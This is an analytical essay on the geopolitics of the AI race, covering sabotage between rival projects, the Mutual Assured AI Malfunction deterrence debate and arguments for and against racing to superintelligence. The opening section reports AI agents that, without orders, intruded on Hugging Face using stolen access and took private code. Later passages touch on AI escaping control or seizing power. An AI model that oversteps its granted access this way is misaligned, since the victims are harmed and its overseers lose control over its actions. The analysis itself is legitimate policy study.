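OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to treat the July intrusion as a shared problem. OpenAI told Hugging Face, the victim, within a day of noticing suspicious activity, and its public notice (OpenAI, 2026) described the two companies as partners in dealing with the intrusion. OpenAI also had records of what its agents had done and let outsiders study those records.

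We can only infer what would have happened if the developer had been American and the victim a Chinese state laboratory, or the reverse. The victim would have seen hundreds of agents working together, using stolen access and taking private code. A government might well think this too organised to be an accident. It might also be alarmed by evidence that seemed reassuring in the real case. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. A military analyst could wrongly conclude that the same behaviour was preparation for a later attack.

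Tracing the intrusion to OpenAI's computers would not have shown whether anyone ordered it. A government that thought deliberate operations six times as likely as runaway agents to cause such an intrusion would put the chance of a deliberate attack at 86%, or at 50% if it thought the two equally likely. A denial would change little, because a guilty government would deny responsibility too.

An admission made before anyone had accused the project would be more convincing, especially with detailed records. But OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were responsible, so a government in its position could have sincerely denied responsibility and then had to withdraw the denial. Even the eventual investigation might not have satisfied an enemy. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact the published report, and the investigators relied heavily on AI systems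 to analyse the records, though they considered those systems often unreliable.

A hostile government might also respond calmly. It might keep the intrusion secret to avoid embarrassment, or suspect that its own agents could cause a similar incident. The July case is therefore evidence that AI systems can carry out a serious attack without an order, but not that such an attack would start a war.

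### Retaliation beyond the projects

A state that retaliates may not limit itself to the other side's AI project, because it may not know where the important work is or may find the project too well protected. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that wanted to cause equal harm might therefore choose an easier target, such as an electricity network or a port.

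Retaliation can also spread because projects share equipment and services with everyone else. The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf interrupted banking as well as computing. If a strike on a power station shut down a laboratory, it might also cut power to hospitals, which would give the victim a much stronger reason to retaliate than a delayed project alone. Global Times warns that any country's chip plants, power grids or communications hubs could come to count as strategic threats.

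Both sides can try to respond in proportion and still escalate. Suppose each side thinks that any attack on it did 50% more harm than the attacker believes, and replies with as much harm as it thinks it suffered. The fourth reply would do about five times the harm that the first attacker intended. This would not happen if both sides agreed on the damage, or if one chose to reply with less than it had suffered.

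RAND designed a simulation game called Breakwater to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). The game also examines how beliefs about the pace of AI affect competitors' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND treats the early results as initial observations and hypotheses, so they can help identify what governments should worry about but not how likely an attack is.

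In another simulation, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies competing over AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves as losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Disruptions to the computer chip supply also made the games less stable, and slowed AI progress without stopping it.

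Other work suggests what might prevent escalation. RAND's societal warfare games led to recommendations for faster attribution and clear plans for escalation. The CSIS researchers expect that players would choose a strong military response only if many people had died. They also expect that fear of rapid escalation would restrain players more against a power of similar strength than against a weaker one such as Iran. They present both expectations as hypotheses to test in further games.

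Players in a wargame do not have to live with the wars they start, and the designers decide which options the players can see. Replacing people with AI players does not solve these problems. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) varied the objectives given to AI players in a wargame between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The answer in their title is "We Don't Know." Escalation in a simulation may come from the players' instructions as well as from the situation being simulated.

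### The case for limited sabotage

A defender of covert sabotage could accept all these dangers and still think it better than the alternatives. If an uncontrolled race is likely to end in disaster, a delay might save many lives. Secrecy can also help avoid war, because a victim that has not publicly accused anyone won't look weak if it chooses not to respond.

Whether a delay makes the world safer depends on how people use it. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Suppose also that sabotage would reduce this to 12% if the victim spent the delay on safety research, but raise it to 26% if the victim cut precautions to make up for lost time. Sabotage would then reduce the average risk only if the victim was more than 43% likely to choose safety research. If sabotage also added one percentage point to the risk of an equally disastrous war, that likelihood would have to be above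 50%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a saboteur would need to know. The saboteur would also need to know which project would lead afterwards, because a delay that hands the lead to a more careless project can increase the danger even if the victim behaves responsibly. Slowing every leading project by the same amount avoids this problem but gives more parties a reason to retaliate.

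The claim that sabotage can replace war is stronger, but it applies only when war was otherwise likely. As in the earlier bargaining example, sabotage also tempts states that would otherwise have left a rival alone. Stuxnet may have helped delay Israel's attack on Iran, as American officials hoped. But the 2015 nuclear agreement and other events came in between, so nobody can say how much of the delay was due to sabotage.

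Even limited sabotage can make later accidents more dangerous. If the victim discovers it and raises its estimate of the chance of further sabotage from 5% to 30%, the next failure in its laboratory will look 68% likely to be an attack instead of 21%. Undiscovered sabotage leaves the victim's suspicion low, but the victim may never repair the damage to its safety tests.

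## Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Sabotage between rival projects could end badly for everyone, including the saboteur. But if states know that rivals will sabotage any attempt to dominate them with AI, they may never make the attempt, and no sabotage would be needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced this form of deterrence as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

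### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that states would have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could invent unmatched weapons, perhaps including a way to disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state with such weapons to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the rival lost control, the AI itself would threaten everyone. A promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure other states, partly because of the commitment problem and partly because even a sincere promise would not prevent an accident.

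The danger depends more on the gap between the two states than on how advanced either one is. The gap could widen fastest in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. If a recursion produced ten years of ordinary progress in one year, a state that started six months before its rival would gain five years of progress before the rival began.

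The next steps in the argument are that states can see such a project coming and can disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They also describe security at most AI companies as lax and the supply chains for the best chips as fragile.

If all this is true, a government planning a bid for dominance would expect its rivals to find and wreck the project before it was finished, so it would not begin. The argument fails if any step is wrong. Rivals that cannot see the project will not know when to act, and they cannot make a real threat without the means to stop it.

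### The escalation ladder and the measures to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A state first spies to learn what its rival is doing. It might then try covert sabotage, followed by overt cyberattacks and, if those fail, physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is broader hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. Escalating in steps gives the victim of a small attack a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that attack was enough.

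Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to make accidental escalation less likely. States would explain in advance which projects they would consider threatening and how they would respond. They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a consumer service.

States would also have to leave their projects open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set a Cold War precedent by limiting missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. But the strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which requires good security. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out everyone except states, yet weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. That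 range may be narrow, and better AI could narrow it further by making ordinary criminals more capable hackers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a dynamic, not advocating attacks, and they write in their abstract that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, says that policymakers "must put this strategy into action", but the strategy includes non-proliferation and competitiveness as well as deterrence, and adopting it does not mean attacking anyone now.

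Some of the confusion comes from the MAIM paper itself. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, accepted that the paper could have been clearer and separated two claims. The first is that states can already cripple one another's large AI projects and would have reason to do so if a rival pulled far ahead. The second is that states should preserve this vulnerability as technology changes. The first could be true and the second still bad advice, for example if keeping projects vulnerable led to a war.

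No known attack on an AI project supports the description, but supporters can answer that no project has yet alarmed a rival enough to provoke an attack.

### Seeing a project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that computing power, chips and data centres, which are the easiest things for a spy to count, may be poor guides to how close a rival is to superintelligence. Better algorithms can matter as much as hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

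Arnold also expects progress to come from many laboratories at once, and in bursts that intelligence agencies may be too slow to follow. Spying creates another problem, because an agent measuring a rival's progress looks much like one stealing the technology. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced than they are.

The United States could overestimate or underestimate the threat from China. It might see China stockpiling chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had an unbeatable lead.

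The higher the stakes, the less certain a state needs to be before it attacks. Suppose an attack always works but does the attacker 10 units of harm through retaliation and damaged relations, and letting a real bid for dominance succeed would do it 50. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance that the bid is real exceeds 20%. If the harm from a successful bid would be 1,000, the threshold drops to 1%, and a state that attacked at that point would be wrong 99 times out of 100. MAIM rests on the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, and that claim also implies that states should accept many mistaken attacks.

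Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for communication and inspection. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does less to show that MAIM would work, because deterrence depends on each state seeing what the other is doing.

### Where to draw the line

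David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he tests the scheme against the usual conditions for deterrence. Several of these concern the red line, the point that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing the line. The state making the threat must be able to detect a crossing and explain beforehand what would count as one.

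Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks a recursion of AI improving AI would take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis considers that line about the latest point at which a state could react. A company might already be using the same systems to write ordinary software, and could quickly switch them to AI research.

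A project may also approach the line gradually. If AI systems did 30% of a laboratory's research one year, 50% the next and 70% the year after, no single step would look like a reason to attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. A state could draw the line earlier, at the development of systems capable of automating research, but a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers also cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training. An earlier line would therefore have to cover much ordinary development.

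Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, yet the threat is convincing only if the state making it can already tell when its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. That state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI unless the rival opened its laboratories, but, as Abecassis says, states have reason to resist such blackmail.

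Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful.

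Vague threats probably work better against a distinct act that a government knows it has committed, such as shutting down a foreign power grid, than against gradual progress. A company that trains a slightly better model may not know that a foreign government sees this as the last step before a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that if communication fails, a first small attack can show the victim that it has crossed a line. This works only if the victim notices the attack and knows who made it and why, which covert sabotage is meant to hide. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the prospect of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who would cause the loss. That is true of the threat, but an anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim may blame an accident or another country.

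Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign observers could monitor either more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins, so the two sides disagree less than the dispute over recursion suggests.

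### Whether losing the project is enough of a threat

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state which halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try to continue.

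Some algebra shows how strong this objection is. Let *W* be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, *q* the probability that rivals stop it, and *m* the harm that the attack does beyond the loss of the prize. Compared with holding back, the bid is worth

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qm*,

so the threat deters it only if

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *m*).

If the attack does no further harm, the right side equals 1, and even a 99% chance of failure does not deter. If *W* is 10, rivals have to be able to stop the project 91% of the time when *m* is 1, but only 25% of the time when *m* is 30.

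Deterrence by denial threatens to make an action fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the benefit of succeeding. MAIM relies on denial at first, so it needs sabotage that works almost every time. Abecassis doubts that sabotage is that reliable. Developers can return to an earlier saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges at Natanz intact. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept going at a slower pace. If denial is unreliable, a state has to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI, which carry a much greater risk of war.

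The formula also assumes that a state that holds back will be safe. Suppose instead that it expects to lose 5 whenever it does not win, because its rival may be racing in secret. If *m* is 10, the chance of successful sabotage must then be 60%, rather than 50%, to deter the state from racing. A threat against one side therefore works better if the other side can show that it is holding back too.

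Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals could tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, and so push the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to divert resources from research to protecting its project. If it hardened the project and refused all negotiation after smaller attacks, it would confirm its hostile intentions.

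The first of these effects could make a race safer, and the second could slow it. The last is less reliable, because a state that wanted only to protect its industry from sabotage would also harden its data centres. If a rival took this as proof of hostile intent, a security dilemma could follow. A regime that slows and redirects a race also offers much less than the original regime, in which no state would dare to seek dominance.

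Delaney suggests that incomplete sabotage might also work by creating distrust. If China tampered with American models, or only claimed to have, the United States might not trust them for sensitive military work and would then find it harder to turn its lead in AI into dominance. But this doubt could also spread to safety tests, and the United States would have reason to treat such tampering as a serious attack.

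### Whether a state would carry out the threat

The threatening state also has to convince its rival that it would attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could do this. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might reasonably prefer an uncertain risk of American domination later to a risk of nuclear war now. Delaney adds that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

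There may also be too many targets. The RAND researchers think neither country could hit them all without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack could hit only the few largest sites, but it would be less likely to stop the project.

Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject RAND's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that stopping it is self-defence. But a state building superintelligence might believe that it was defending itself too, and would then be more likely to retaliate than to accept the sabotage as fair.

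In defending MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja cite American nuclear threats to show that vague threats can deter attacks on infrastructure. If such threats work, they should also deter rivals from attacking American data centres, but MAIM requires rivals to threaten those attacks. The example would support MAIM only if everyone expected the United States to treat data centres differently from its power grid.

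Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could exploit this by hardening its AI projects, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack on them. The two states would then be playing chicken, with one threatening to sabotage and the other threatening to retaliate. They call this course risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation.

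### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards AI dominance |
| What the response threatens | The attacker's whole society | An AI project at first, and more if that fails |
| Whether the victim can retaliate after losing | Yes, with weapons that survive the attack | Perhaps not, once the rival has superintelligence |
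| Whether striking first pays | No, because the victim will strike back | Yes, if it stops the project and the rival does not retaliate heavily |

Under MAD, each side could let the other build and keep nuclear weapons, because enough of its own would survive an attack to make attacking suicidal. A government that saw something alarming on radar could therefore wait to learn more without losing its ability to respond. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose that ability for good. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, while MAIM makes striking first a standing policy.

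Wildeford and Delaney list other features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack. A state can see missiles coming, usually knows who launched them, and can be almost certain that its own retaliation will succeed. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, while an AI system might escape control before anyone had decided to use it. Both superpowers understood how nuclear deterrence worked, but it may be that few officials understand MAIM.

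Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two situations differ, and say they drew the parallel mainly to explain the idea. They describe MAIM as preemption, though most of the attacks it involves would be preventive in the usual sense. In their view, MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so critics should not judge it by whether retaliation would succeed. They also hold it to a lower standard than MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM would only have to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states could move to a system they could verify.

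They prefer the comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote in September 2025, before the war of 2026, and the record since then is discouraging. The first bombing campaign delayed the programme by only about six months and left inspectors unable to find the uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack that leaves inspectors unable to track a project would especially damage MAIM, because each side has to keep watching the other after any sabotage.

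### Reasons to hurry and to hide

A rival can carry out the threat only while the project is unfinished. The project's owner can therefore escape the threat by finishing sooner or by hiding the work until it is too late to stop.

Suppose a project takes twelve months, and rivals can see it throughout and have a 10% chance of stopping it each month. It has a 28% chance of being completed, or 53% if the developers skip the last six months, which are for testing. The finished product has a 90% chance of being safe with full testing and a 70% chance without those six months. The chance of finishing with a safe product is therefore 25% with full testing and 37% without, so the threat of sabotage makes skipping those months of testing more attractive.

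Whether the developers hurry depends on how bad they think being stopped is compared with causing a disaster. If success is worth 1 and a disaster 0, hurrying is the better choice for developers who value being stopped at less than about 0.47. A state that thinks being stopped is nearly as bad as a disaster would therefore cut the testing, even if no rival were close to finishing first.

A project could also raise its chance of survival to 53% by staying hidden for the first six of its twelve months, and it could still do all its testing. In this example hiding is safer than haste, if the developers are as careful in secret as they would be in public. But a secret project also makes rivals less sure they would notice the next one in time.

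Barnett and Scher describe the problem using breakout time, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Deterrence holds only if rivals can detect and stop the advance within that time. If they need four months to detect it and three to stop it, a breakout time of ten months leaves them three months to spare. If better algorithms shorten the breakout time to five months, rivals can no longer wait for clear evidence and have to attack on suspicion.

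Each side can then come to fear that the other will attack out of fear. Arnold describes a state that is close to superintelligence, expects its rival to attack for that reason, and so decides to attack first. Mazarr adds that a state that finished before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack, and so escape punishment for racing. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats.

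Hendrycks and Khoja think that hiding a project would be difficult, and that protecting it against every kind of attack would take so much time and effort that its owner would become less competitive. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data centre while its rival was still building it. That would be a clearer red line than a level of AI ability, because satellites are more likely to detect an excavation than an algorithm. The threat would address attempts to hide a project but not attempts to rush one, and it would fail if dangerous AI stopped needing large data centres.

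### The questions on which the scheme depends

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the prediction to three claims. In his version, the United States is in the lead and China threatens sabotage. He gives a probability for each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
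| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. That figure is sensitive to small changes of opinion, since raising every estimate by ten percentage points would bring it to 39%, and lowering every estimate by ten would bring it to 15%. It may also leave out the best outcome for MAIM. If the threat kept the United States from ever racing, China would not attack, and Delaney's second claim would be false even though deterrence had succeeded.

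China might expect to keep its power, since even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government could fail to see the danger in time. Even if the United States had an advantage that guaranteed victory, a few surviving Chinese warheads would still put American cities at risk in a confrontation, so the United States might prefer to leave China alone.

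China might see the danger and still not attack if it expected to catch up quickly or steal the finished model. But it would struggle to trust any promise the United States made before gaining such power. Delaney considers an unusual remedy, in which the United States would instruct its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits.

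How the United States would respond to a Chinese threat of sabotage depends partly on what China offers in return. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, which favours a settlement. But if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be much more likely to escalate. The threat would be easier to accept if China also limited its own development, because American leaders could then present a slowdown as a response to safety concerns instead of a surrender.

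Delaney thinks that whether anyone should want MAIM to succeed depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that the United States dominated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American government values the shared future at 0.9, the American-dominated one at 1, and either a nuclear war or an AI disaster at 0. If researchers have an 80% chance of making the technology safe during a long slowdown and a 50% chance in a race, MAIM is better as long as its risk of nuclear war is below 31%. If their chance in a race is 70%, the acceptable risk of war falls to less than 3%. The case for threatening sabotage is therefore strongest for people who think that a race would probably end in disaster and that researchers would use the extra time well.

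A government that wants MAIM to work should put its data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, while one that wants to win the race should harden and disperse its projects and promise severe retaliation. Delaney finds some measures useful either way, including research on making AI safe and on verifying agreements.

### How MAIM compares with other regimes

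Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, including a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, and rate the risks of each.

| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project aiming at dominance | High | Low | High | High |
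| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of people who strongly favour a halt, not measurements. They rate threatened sabotage as carrying less risk of losing control and of misuse than light regulation, but more risk of war. The improvement depends on sabotage, or the fear of it, keeping AI development slow. If it led to hidden and hurried projects instead, the risk of losing control might not fall.

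Barnett and Scher are unsure how long such a regime could last. Each act of sabotage reveals a weakness that the targeted state can repair, so states might eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other. Even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither sought dominance, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. A state that feared only domination would then have no reason to stop its rival, even though the AI could still escape control.

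Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is close to the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch it closely and try not to fall far behind. They would also hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making it more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, with no single moment when one state could dominate the others. If he is right, leaving data centres open to attack would invite sabotage for little benefit. But if a recursion could transform the balance of power within months, dispersing and hardening data centres would remove one of the few ways other states could stop it. Governments would have to choose between these policies before they knew which forecast was right, because they could not quickly move or rebuild their largest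 data centres.

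## Whether trying to win the race is the safer course

MAIM is meant to stop any state from winning the race. A government could instead conclude that the safest course is to win it, and the American government says it intends to. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump said in September 2026 that the country was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already set out the reasoning in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington.

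### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner expected states with superintelligence to dominate those without it, so he wanted the United States to compete fiercely and stay well ahead. A healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of its advantage while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. It could spend that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because in the model a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions.

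The argument also depends on who the rival is. If China won, its government might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad, or it might take fewer precautions while building it. American restraint might prevent neither and only change who finished first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing, but one of its examples shows how reasonable racing can look. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and, if it holds back, a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so a state that puts its survival first would go ahead.

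That comparison leaves out a lot. Holding back would be safer if racing also raised the risk of an equally disastrous war by more than ten percentage points, or if American restraint made China more cautious and brought the 20% below 10%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give other reasons for speed, though they conclude against racing. If AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may also need highly capable systems, both to study and to help with the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher to provide such help. And if AI systems start to speed up AI research, a small early lead could grow quickly.

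A project that plans to use its lead for safety work gains nothing by skipping safety work to extend that lead, unless the work is more productive when done later, as people who want AI's help with safety research expect. Suppose a project is two months ahead and skips four months of safety work. It is now six months ahead, but doing the skipped work brings its lead back to two months. If its rival also skips four months, the lead stays at two months and both projects have lost the work. A lead gained through extra researchers or computers could be used for additional safety work.

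The United States would also have to choose to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would treat a safety regime as an important goal, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. He also seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate it into accepting the regime or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

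### How the assumptions turn against racing

Katzke and Futerman do not dispute the racers' assumptions. They accept them for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow.

| Assumption | Why the case for racing needs it | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence brings a sudden leap in military power | With gradual progress, rivals could keep pace | Developers have little time to work out how to control it |
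| It can overcome nuclear deterrence | Otherwise a nuclear power could survive losing the race | Rivals have reason to attack the project, and a system that escaped control could overpower its makers |
| States put survival first and understand the stakes | Otherwise rivals would have no reason to race | Rivals will recognise the project as a threat to their survival |

On these assumptions, a state could avoid provoking an attack only if its rivals did not understand the danger, could not see the project, or expected to win themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could not rely on any of these. Rivals who did not understand the danger would not be racing, so nobody would need to beat them. A project of this size would be very hard to hide. Rivals who expected to win would have to be close behind, leaving the leader no time for precautions. Espionage does not solve the problem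 either, because rivals who can steal the leader's work will progress faster, and those who cannot will have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to lose control. They argue only that the risk is higher if superintelligence would be decisive than if it would not. They also warn that the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Haste and secrecy would leave little room for public oversight, so an American victory might end American democracy, even though protecting it was a reason to race.

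A supporter of racing can reply that the assumptions need not all hold at once. China might not take superintelligence seriously now but might in three years, and the United States could use the interval to get far ahead. This is a reasonable answer to the point about unaware rivals, but it requires the United States to keep its programme quiet, and American leaders are announcing it publicly.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. (Their table gives these values only if the column player's payoff is listed first. In the usual order, restraint would be better whatever the rival did.) With these values, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above 11%, so even weak verification would be enough.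 But the threshold is this low because a mutual race is rated almost as bad as defeat. A government that rated a mutual race at 5 and racing alone at 6 would have to be 56% sure that its rival would hold back.

### Accepting only part of the first assumption

Many people think superintelligence might be decisive but aren't convinced. Whether they escape the trap depends on how much their doubts reduce each danger.

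Suppose two states agree on the probability, *d*, that the first to finish will gain a decisive advantage. If it does, the loser suffers a loss of 100. Racing costs 5 and raises a state's chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when

30*d* > 5,

or when *d* is above about 17%. A rival that is sure to lose can stop the project by attacking it, at a cost of 30 to itself. It will attack if 100*d* is greater than 30, so only if *d* is above 30%. Between 17% and 30%, racing pays and does not provoke an attack. Someone who half believes in a decisive advantage can therefore escape the part of the trap that concerns war.

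Racing is worthwhile without provoking sabotage only under narrow conditions, though. If the rival would lose only 3 by sabotaging the project, it would do so whenever *d* was above 3%, which covers every case where racing is worthwhile. The two states may also disagree about *d*, so a leader that puts it at 20% can still provoke a rival that puts it at 40%. And at 20%, racing brings a net gain of only 1, so it stops being worthwhile if haste adds more than one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that also means a loss of 100.

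One could also accept part of the assumption and expect a large advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, but a state would also have less reason to fear losing the race. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The danger of losing control of a system would shrink less than the danger of war, because a system could do enormous harm without being able to defeat an army.

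Assuming that the advantage builds up slowly would not help much, because rivals would then see it coming and have time to catch up or interfere.

### Which payoffs carry the argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote the triple-risk paper with Rendall, start with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them, then revise them. The table shows each version, with the last column calculated from the other four.

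| Version | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never pays |
| More dangerous race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never pays |
| Smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never pays, equal at 100% |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |

They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think it could end in several kinds of catastrophe. AI systems with the wrong goals might seize power, or a small group might use obedient ones to do so. A state might start a preventive war. Rapid change might bring one disruption after another until societies broke down, or lead people to gradually hand power to AI systems because competition rewarded it. Better alignment research deals directly only with systems that have the wrong goals. The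 other dangers call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a system dangerous helps only if its developers can stop, and competition makes stopping harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one arrives. They get more capable systems sooner, as supporters of racing want, but have done less safety work by the time systems reach any given level of capability.

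The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race.

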